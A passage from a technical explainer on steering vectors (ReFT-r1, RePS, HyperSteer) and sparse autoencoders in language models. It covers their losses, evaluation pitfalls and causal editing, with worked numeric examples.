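where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. During training, the edit adds the same multiple of w to every token's activation:

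hᵢ + (mean of the k largest scores in the text) · w

Suppose a text has five tokens whose dot products with w are 4, −1, 0.5, 2 and 0, and k is 2. The scores are 4, 0, 0.5, 2 and 0. The mean of the top two is 3, so the edit adds 3w to all five activations. The loss is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with the edit in place) + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the usual language-modelling loss, which is lower when the vector makes the example text more likely. The second term is an L1 penalty on only the scores outside the top k. It grows with their absolute values, so minimising it pushes them towards zero. Its weight, λ, is 0.5 in the example.

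The two terms work together because the edit's size depends on the detection scores. A large push towards the concept requires high scores on at least a few tokens, while the penalty discourages high scores on the rest. After training, the researcher drops the automatic scaling and uses w like any other steering vector, adding αw and choosing α by trying a range of strengths.

Using one vector for both jobs is a compromise, because the best direction for measuring a concept can differ from the best one for writing it, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. In AxBench, ordinary linear probes detected concepts about as well as ReFT-r1 did but were nearly useless for steering. ReFT-r1 seems to steer better because its training loss includes the steering effect, although this doesn't guarantee that w is the best direction for either job.

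### A dictionary that starts from the labels

Training a ReFT-r1 vector requires only a small dataset. For their main experiments, Wu, Arora and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, at less than $0.00006 per example. They then repeated the procedure for about 16,000 concepts to build a dictionary that pairs each concept's label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", with a direction in activation space. They call this approach supervised dictionary learning.

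Each concept is chosen before its vector is trained, whereas a sparse autoencoder's directions are labeled after they are learned. A user who needs a missing concept can train one more vector without changing the others. But the dictionary can only contain concepts that someone has thought of, and the quality of each vector is limited by the text generated for it. The loss also doesn't require the 16,000 vectors to add up to the model's activations, so the dictionary is a collection of separate detectors and steering vectors that doesn't account for everything in a given activation.

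The two kinds of dictionary aren't fully independent. Wu, Arora and colleagues took their list of concepts from labels that an automatic pipeline had generated for Gemma 2 sparse autoencoders. These labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so the supervised dictionary has the same bias.

### Training on preferences

The language-modelling loss only ever rewards text that contains the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues replaced it with a loss on pairs. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses an ordinary response y and a response yᶜ that brings in the concept, both to the same instruction x. With the steering vector added, the model should prefer yᶜ. RePS measures this preference as

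Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x, steered) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x, steered)

Dividing by the number of tokens, |yᶜ| or |y|, keeps longer responses from counting more. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model assigns yᶜ a much lower probability than y.

RePS also trains the opposite case. It removes the activation's component along w and asks the model to prefer y. The removal is

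h − ReLU(h · w) w / ‖w‖²

For h = (1, 2, 3) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2w from h gives (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which has no component along w. If the dot product is negative, the activation does not change. A second preference, Δ⁻, is how strongly the model favours y after the removal. The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function.

RePS is called "reference-free" because, unlike BiPO, an older preference method, it doesn't compare each probability with that of the unedited model. BiPO's comparison keeps the steered model close to its normal behaviour, which makes little sense when the aim is, for example, to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about programming. For steering vectors, RePS beat the language-modelling loss on all six combinations of model and concept set, though only slightly on the two largest models. It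 beat BiPO by a wide margin in every comparison between them.

The same vectors can suppress a concept when applied with a negative strength. A system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept works better, unless users try to override it. When users told Gemma 3 27B to ignore its system prompt, the system prompt method scored at most 0.275 on suppression, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. Users can contradict an instruction in their messages, but they have no direct way to switch off an edit to the activations.

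The strength α turned out to matter a great deal during training as well. Earlier work had trained vectors with α fixed at 1 and adjusted it afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues drew α at random during training, which made training more stable. Bao and colleagues trained α together with the vector v. One training step changes the product αv by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

and they wanted each of the three terms to keep a steady size as the model's width n grows, so that α and v both learn and neither blows up. This requires the product of the two learning rates to stay constant as n grows. In practice they start the entries of v at a size of about 1/√n, start α in proportion to √n, and give α the higher learning rate.

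On Gemma 2 2B, the same edit h + αv scored 0.07 with α fixed at 1 during training, 0.66 with random α and 0.74 with trained α. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that no vector at that layer can steer the model, since the failure may come from how α was set during training.

### Generating the edit from a description

All of these methods need new data and a new training run for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a hypernetwork to produce a steering vector from a description. For example, the description might be "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the prompt to be steered might ask how to sort a list of numbers. The hypernetwork is a copy of the language model without its later layers. It processes the description, and a small network converts its final activation into a vector Δ, which is added to the steered model's activations.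 Training adjusts the hypernetwork to make the wanted response more likely, using about 16,000 descriptions with 72 prompts each.

The best version also attends to the steered model's activations on the prompt, using a simplified form of the HyperDAS design. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.934 on concepts not seen in training. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 on a different set of concepts, with a separately trained vector for each. Performance on unseen concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions. Starting the hypernetwork from the language model's own weights also helped, which suggests that the hypernetwork relies on what the model had already learned about the meaning of the description.

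The hypernetwork has far more parameters than a ReFT-r1 vector and takes a lot of compute to train, so it is only worth training for use across many concepts. The best version also takes the prompt as input, so it produces a different vector for the same concept with each prompt, and there is no single direction to inspect as there was with ReFT-r1. Sun and colleagues looked for a shared geometric structure among the vectors for a single concept and found none in their initial experiments. A version given only the description produced one vector per concept, but scored just 0.633 on unseen concepts. FLAS, a newer hypernetwork method included in the comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), moves further away from a single direction per concept. It learns a velocity field, which gives every point in activation space its own direction and speed of movement towards the concept.

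### What a trained edit is evidence for

If a rank-4 edit at one layer makes a model refuse nearly everything, then a small change there is enough to cause refusal, but the unedited model may not use the same subspace when it refuses. Unlike the source values in DAS, the value LoReFT inserts, Wh + b, may be one the model never produces. *ReFT* acknowledges this problem and suggests that the method may work by creating "new causal pathways" or by changing the strength of existing ones.

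ReFT's memorisation experiments illustrate how much a tiny edit can add. The edit had rank 1 and acted at one layer, on the last token of a short, fixed prompt. It left out W, so it only set one coordinate to a learned constant. For LLaMA 7B, this takes 4,096 numbers for the direction and one for the constant. After training, the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake, and this worked at most of the layers. The 13B model reached 2,560 tokens.

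Some of this text must have come from the models' weights, and the edit seems mainly to have triggered its recitation. The book was very likely in the training data, and recall was much worse when its words were scrambled. The models could recall random sequences of at most 128 tokens. For those sequences, the edit must have supplied all the information about which tokens to produce, because the weights and the prompt were fixed and neither contained them.

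Another experiment in the same appendix assigned a random token to each of many ID numbers and trained one rank-1 edit, shared by all prompts, to make the model answer each ID with its token. The edit worked for up to 256 IDs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the 13B LLaMA model. *ReFT* takes this as evidence that token identities overlap in the original activations and that a learned direction can partly separate them. That may be right, but the pairing of IDs and tokens was random, so the unedited model can't have contained it. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model already stored the relevant variable.

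Trained directions also aren't unique. Bao and colleagues report that the best vector for editing a few prompt tokens differs from the best one for editing the whole sequence, and that the two work through different mechanisms. Either can be enough to steer the model on the same concept, so successful steering alone doesn't show which, if either, is the direction the model uses to represent that concept.

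The best evidence for a closer link between edits and the model's own structure comes from an experiment that combines two edits. *ReFT* splits a rank-8 subspace into two perpendicular halves, training one to complete English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions. Asked how to reduce air pollution, the model gave a brief German phrase with only the German half active, a list of tips in English with only the other half active, and a list of tips in German with both. No training example had combined the two skills, so the edits did more than reproduce their training examples. But the evidence is a couple of sample answers, and it concerns whether the two edits interfere with each other. It doesn't show whether the model normally keeps language and instruction-following in those subspaces.

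*ReFT* also argues that because a low-rank edit spread over many neurons can make a base model follow instructions, there is a "serious challenge" to research that interprets neurons one at a time. This conclusion is too strong. The result shows that distributed edits can control a model effectively, but the units that are effective for control needn't be the ones in which the model computes.

A researcher who wants to know whether the unedited model uses a trained subspace has to run a further test. One option is to keep R, discard W and b, and swap the subspace's contents between ordinary inputs, as in DAS. Another is to remove the subspace's contents to test whether the model needs them. The suppression results for RePS come close to a necessity test, but they rely on a negative strength, which pushes the activation past zero in the opposite direction. A strong enough push could suppress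 a concept even if the model never used that direction to express it.

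## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary it learns during training. Unlike distributed alignment search and representation fine-tuning, it trains on activations alone. Researchers hope the learned directions are the ones along which the model stores its features.

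### From activation to code and back

An SAE encodes an activation h as a list of m numbers, z, and then decodes z into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

E is an m × d matrix, D is a d × m matrix, and a and c are learned biases. The dictionary size m is usually many times larger than d. The activation function σ sets most entries of z to zero, which makes z a sparse code. Each entry of z, called a latent, has an encoder vector (its row of E), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (its column of D), which it adds to the reconstruction. Papers that write activations as rows instead of columns transpose both matrices, so their decoder vectors are the rows of D.

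A made-up example has two-dimensional activations and three dictionary directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same vectors, and there are no biases. For h = (3, 0.2), the dot products are 3, 0.2 and −1.96. If σ is ReLU, the code is (3, 0.2, 0), and the reconstruction is exactly h, but it uses two latents, and the second contributes very little.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs of this kind on Pythia, a family of small open language models. They minimised

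‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' values, which are never negative. The length of each dictionary vector was fixed at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening its vector to match. Neither term measures what the text means or how the model uses the activation later.

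The two terms conflict. With more active latents, the SAE can rebuild h more exactly, but the code is harder to interpret. The weight λ sets the balance, and researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, the average number of active latents. However, an SAE can do well on both measures and still reveal nothing about the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every point in the space.

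### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty removes weak latents, but it also shrinks strong ones. In the example with λ = 0.4, the loss for the first latent, (3 − z)² + 0.4z, is smallest at z = 2.8 instead of 3. The loss for the second, (0.2 − z)² + 0.4z, is smallest at z = 0 for non-negative z. The code is now sparse, but the reconstruction is (2.8, 0), which understates the activation along the one important direction.

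Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the code in the example is (3, 0, 0), and the strong latent keeps its full value. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. At the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU, and the gap grew with dictionary size. One drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much information its activation holds. The BatchTopK variant relaxes this by keeping the largest values across a batch of tokens.

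JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it are unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. With a threshold of 0.5, the example again gives (3, 0, 0). In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents, whatever their size. With this penalty, the thresholds are hard to learn because a tiny change in θ usually changes neither the code nor the loss, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly with θ, because some values always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from those values.

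On Google's Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU was at least as accurate as TopK at the same sparsity and often slightly better. Both produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than an older design did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary.

Large dictionaries also have dead latents, which stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. They initialized each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the live latents miss.

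### What the reconstruction leaves out

The simplest measure of the reconstruction error is explained variance,

1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. This measure treats all errors of the same size alike, although the model may depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little of the variance.

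A more relevant test replaces h with ĥ while the model runs and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", a scale on which 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 reached 98.2%. If the model's loss were 2 normally and 12 after zeroing, that score would mean a loss of 2.18.

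Gao and colleagues prefer to measure an SAE's effect on a model by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. By this measure, inserting their SAE with 16 million latents made GPT-4 about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A description of GPT-4 in terms of these latents therefore omits much of what the model uses.

It isn't clear what the error consists of. Some of it comes from features that have no latent because they are too rare, and larger dictionaries reduce that part. But when Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error as dictionaries grew, the fit was much better with a constant term, which represents error that remains at any dictionary size. They suggest that activations may contain other structure, or noise, that no sparse code can capture.

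The damage can also depend on training choices that seem minor. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained tiny transformers on artificial grammars and checked whether they still produced valid strings when SAE reconstructions replaced their activations. For a simple fragment of English, an average of 92% of the strings were valid with TopK SAEs and 0.3% with L1 SAEs. When the researchers normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions, the TopK figure fell to 0.4%.

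### One vector to detect, another to write

Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors in the encoder and decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it. Most later SAEs learn the two sets of vectors separately. In the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, a "cat" latent would need the probe vector (1, −1) in the encoder and the representation vector (1, 0) in the decoder.

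The encoder vector has to cancel interference from other features, so it is a poor guide to what the model itself writes. The loss pushes decoder vectors towards the directions that make up activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as a set of linear probes without labels and the decoder as generative, so they take the decoder vectors as the learned features. To change a latent's value from z to α, they decode the altered code and then add back the original reconstruction error. This adds (α − z) times the decoder vector to h and leaves the error unchanged, including any part of the concept that it contains.

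All this assumes that the SAE has found the directions in which the model stores information. Training fits each decoder vector to help reconstruct activations alongside the rest of the dictionary, so the model may not store anything in that direction.

### How latents get their names

Training yields thousands of latents but no description of what each one responds to. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity on other texts.

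Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries give a fair idea of the results:

| Description written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
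| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

In early layers, SAE latents had much higher average scores than single neurons, random directions and principal components, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. This may be a weakness of the SAEs, or later latents may be harder to describe from input text alone. The model that wrote the descriptions was not given information about how each latent affected the output.

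Predicting a latent's exact activity takes a lot of compute, so most pipelines now use a classification test. In detection scoring, the judging model predicts which texts contain tokens that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given texts with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Descriptions that are too broad can score well on both tests. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still scored well. Randomly chosen texts rarely contain the near-misses that would expose such a mistake, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

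Jørgensen and Hansen used labels from people instead of automatic ones. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and looked for latents that were active on most posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and on few others. They also filtered latents by a proxy for their effect on the output. They argue that automatic labels had made SAEs look worse at steering than they are. But their method can only find concepts that somebody has used as a tag, so it loses part of the advantage of learning without labels.

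Many researchers use published SAEs instead of training their own. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model, with between about 16,000 and one million latents each. Gemma Scope 2 extends this to the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts automatically generated labels for many of these latents.

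### Splitting and absorption

A label such as "legal terms" suggests that the latent corresponds to a single feature, which the model uses wherever that concept comes up. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a dictionary that contains, for every feature in the network, a vector close to it. However, the sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary that doesn't meet this aim.

One of these reasons leads to splitting, where several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Even in Cunningham and colleagues' fairly small dictionaries, several latents covered apostrophes. One covered most of them, another covered "I'll" and "we'll", and another covered "don't" and "won't". Splitting may be harmless if the narrow latents form a natural hierarchy, but then it makes little sense to ask which dictionary size gives the model's real features.

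Features with more than one dimension make the problem worse. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a plane. An SAE could cover this plane with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, but most days would then need two active latents, whereas with seven latents, one per day, each day needs only one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that the standard loss favours extra directions inside such a subspace over a minimal set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that if a model stores concepts along curves, we should expect many latents that each cover a small stretch. Each latent might then look like a separate concept, and nothing in the dictionary would mark them as parts of one structure.

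Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion". On "lion", both should be active. But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the "starts with L" direction in the decoder vector for "lion" and leaving the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser. The general latent then seems to mean "starts with L" but has arbitrary exceptions, so removing it would leave the information in place for "lion".

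More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than ones trained on 500 million. Nor can more data resolve every confusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can separate them without further assumptions. In experiments on a word-level task, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that in a real language model, a concept usually corresponds to several latents and a latent to several concepts.

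### Different seeds give different dictionaries

If SAEs recover the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximizing the pairs' total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

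Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction between two seeds was 30%. Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.87, and its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Any single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would have found.

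The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. They also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain why another group found good matches between neighbouring layers.

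The best reply so far is that the unstable latents don't matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7 but using only decoder vectors. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions mostly concerned surface patterns, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

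Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different seeds lie in similar subspaces, so the SAEs may be using different axes to describe the same region. This fits the account of multidimensional features above. But the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% of the whole activation space, so knowing that a latent lies in one doesn't narrow down its direction much. The reply works well for someone who wants the main contents of a layer, but less well for someone looking for a rare concept, because rare latents are the most likely to depend on the seed.

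The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The fraction of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at the smaller data sizes, so good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary has stopped changing.

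### SAEs against random baselines

Because the true components of real activations are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active ones. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 directions, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, explained variance was 0.71 for all four designs tested, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

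This test has 32 times as many features as dimensions, which makes it more demanding than earlier toy studies in which SAEs recovered the true features, where the ratio was mostly about two. Ignoring constants, the bound from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng implies that reading 3,200 features linearly with 20 active at once would take over 3,000 dimensions, and an SAE's encoder is linear before it applies its threshold. SAEs might do better on real models if those models keep interference lower. Still, designs that recovered 7% and 43% of the directions had the same explained variance, so explained variance can't show how many true features an SAE has found.

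Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations and compared ordinary SAEs with ones in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They tried three baselines:

- A frozen decoder, whose vectors keep their random starting values.
- A frozen encoder, whose vectors do the same, so that training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
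- A "soft-frozen" decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. They explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained JumpReLU SAE, and their average label score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. On a test of whether a single latent can predict a concept such as a text's language, even the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

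The claim by Korznikov and colleagues that their baselines "match" trained SAEs holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. A vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction determined by training, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction, at 0.58 and 0.60. They also scored only about 0.6 on RAVEL's editing test, where the trained SAE scored above 0.7 and doing nothing would score about 0.5. Trained SAEs therefore capture something that random vectors lack. The experiment casts more doubt on the label scores and the single-latent test than on SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

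A related experiment randomised the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test was working, because a control in which every token received fresh random noise as its embedding scored near chance.

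A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on which tokens it received. An SAE can therefore find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. The SAEs had found different things in the two kinds of model, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

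Other comparisons gave more support to the scores. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random weights in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. SAEs on models of chess games also did considerably better with trained weights, perhaps because useful chess concepts, unlike words, aren't directly present in the input.

SAEBench, the field's standard test suite, has similar problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited it by rerunning its tests with new seeds, applying them to artificial data with known features, and checking whether scores distinguished early from late stages of training. Two SAEBench measures, which test whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept, failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The most reliable measure was a version of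 the probing test, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

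## Causal tests with sparse autoencoder latents

Reconstruction error and label scores don't show how the language model uses a latent. To find out, a researcher has to change the latent's value while the model runs and see how the output changes. A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents or more, so the researcher also needs a way to choose which to change. The texts that activate a latent are often a poor guide to what changing it will do.

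### Four ways to change a latent

Take a made-up SAE with two-dimensional activations, no decoder bias, and three decoder vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation h = (2.2, 1.7), suppose the encoder gives the code (1, 0, 2). The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), so the error is (0, 0.1). A researcher can change the third latent in four ways:

- Ablating the latent sets it to zero. The code (1, 0, 0) decodes to (1, 0), and adding the error back gives (1, 0.1).
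- Clamping sets it to a chosen value. With a value of 5, the code (1, 0, 5) decodes to (4, 4), and with the error the activation is (4, 4.1).
- Adding puts a multiple of the decoder vector on top of h. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) also gives (4, 4.1).
- Copying gives the latent the value it has on another input. If that value is 0.5, the activation becomes (1.3, 0.5).

Clamping the latent to 5 and adding 3 times its decoder vector have the same effect here only because the latent started at 2. On a token where the latent is inactive, clamping adds 5 times the vector, while the other edit still adds 3 times the vector. On a token where the latent is at 7, clamping lowers it to 5. Clamping gives the latent the same value on every token, while adding keeps the differences between tokens and doesn't require running the encoder.

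The best clamp value varies between latents. On Gemma 2 9B, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values between 100 and 575 for each latent and chose the best one.

The error matters because the researcher wants to change one latent and nothing else. Without the error, the activation would move from (2.2, 1.7) to (2.2, 1.6) even if the third latent stayed at 2. That change is small, but reconstructions of real activations can damage a model badly, as they did for GPT-4, and the damage would be mixed up with the effect of the edit. If the researcher adds the error back, the activation stays exactly the same when the latent keeps its original value.

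Some experiments, including those of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) and Menon and colleagues, pass the edited reconstruction to the next layer without adding back the reconstruction error. The fair baseline for such an experiment is a run with the unedited reconstruction, also without the error, because the normal model differs from the edited run in both the edit and the missing error.

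Even with the error added back, editing one latent can change others. Suppose the encoder in the example uses the same three vectors as the decoder, with biases of −1.2, −1.7 and −0.68, which produce the code (1, 0, 2). Running this encoder on the edited activation (4, 4.1) gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third latent has the chosen value, but the other two have also risen because their directions aren't perpendicular to the third latent's direction. Later layers receive the activation, not the code, so they may respond as though all three latents had changed.

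### One formula for all the edits

Write z′ for the code after latent i has been set to α, and Dᵢ for its decoder vector. The edited activation is the new reconstruction plus the old error:

Dz′ + c + (h − Dz − c) = h + D(z′ − z) = h + (α − zᵢ)Dᵢ

So the edit is (target − current value) × direction. DAS and LoReFT edits have the same form, with r directions instead of one:

| Edit | Direction | Current value | Target |
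|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Rows of R, trained to reproduce an algorithm's predictions | Rb | Rs, taken from a source input |
| LoReFT | Rows of R, trained to produce wanted outputs | Rh | Wh + b, learned |
| Clamping a latent | Decoder vector, trained to reconstruct activations | zᵢ | Chosen by the researcher |
| Ablating a latent | Decoder vector | zᵢ | 0 |
| Copying a latent | Decoder vector | zᵢ | The latent's value on another input |

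Adding a steering vector also fits this form if the target is the current value plus a constant. Copying a latent is then very close to a rank-1 DAS exchange, except that the direction comes from an SAE trained without a hypothesis to match.

The remaining difference is how each method measures the current value. DAS measures and writes it with the same orthonormal rows, so the coordinate exactly equals the target after the edit. An SAE measures it with the encoder but writes with the decoder. If a latent is inactive on a token where its concept is present, as the absorbed "starts with L" latent is on "lion", ablating it has no effect there.

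For the same reason, ablating a latent isn't the same as removing its direction. The activation (2.2, 1.7) has a component of 2.68 along (0.6, 0.8). Setting the third latent to zero removes 2 of this and leaves 0.68, which comes from the first latent and the error. Projecting out the direction would leave 0. Both edits are reasonable tests of necessity, but one can break a behaviour that survives the other.

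### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Ablating tens of thousands of latents in separate runs for each latent and token position takes too long. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used gradients to estimate the effects instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia 70M.

One of their examples compares the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric m is log P("are") − log P("is"), so it is higher when the model leans towards the plural verb. The exact effect of a latent is the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that latent's value copied from "The teachers". The estimate is

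effect ≈ (∂m/∂z) · (z on "The teachers" − z on "The teacher")

where the gradient ∂m/∂z comes from the run on "The teacher". Suppose a latent for singular subjects has the value 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and its gradient is −0.4. Copying should then raise m by about −0.4 × (0 − 2) = 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent in the model.

The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. This assumption fails when, for example, the effect levels off. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two values. When they had single inputs instead of pairs, they estimated the effect of setting each latent to zero.

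They then kept the latents with the largest effects and estimated in a similar way how much these latents influence the metric through one another. They call the resulting graph a sparse feature circuit. Its nodes also include the reconstruction errors, which made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Including them shows how much of a behaviour passes through parts of the activations that the dictionary doesn't cover.

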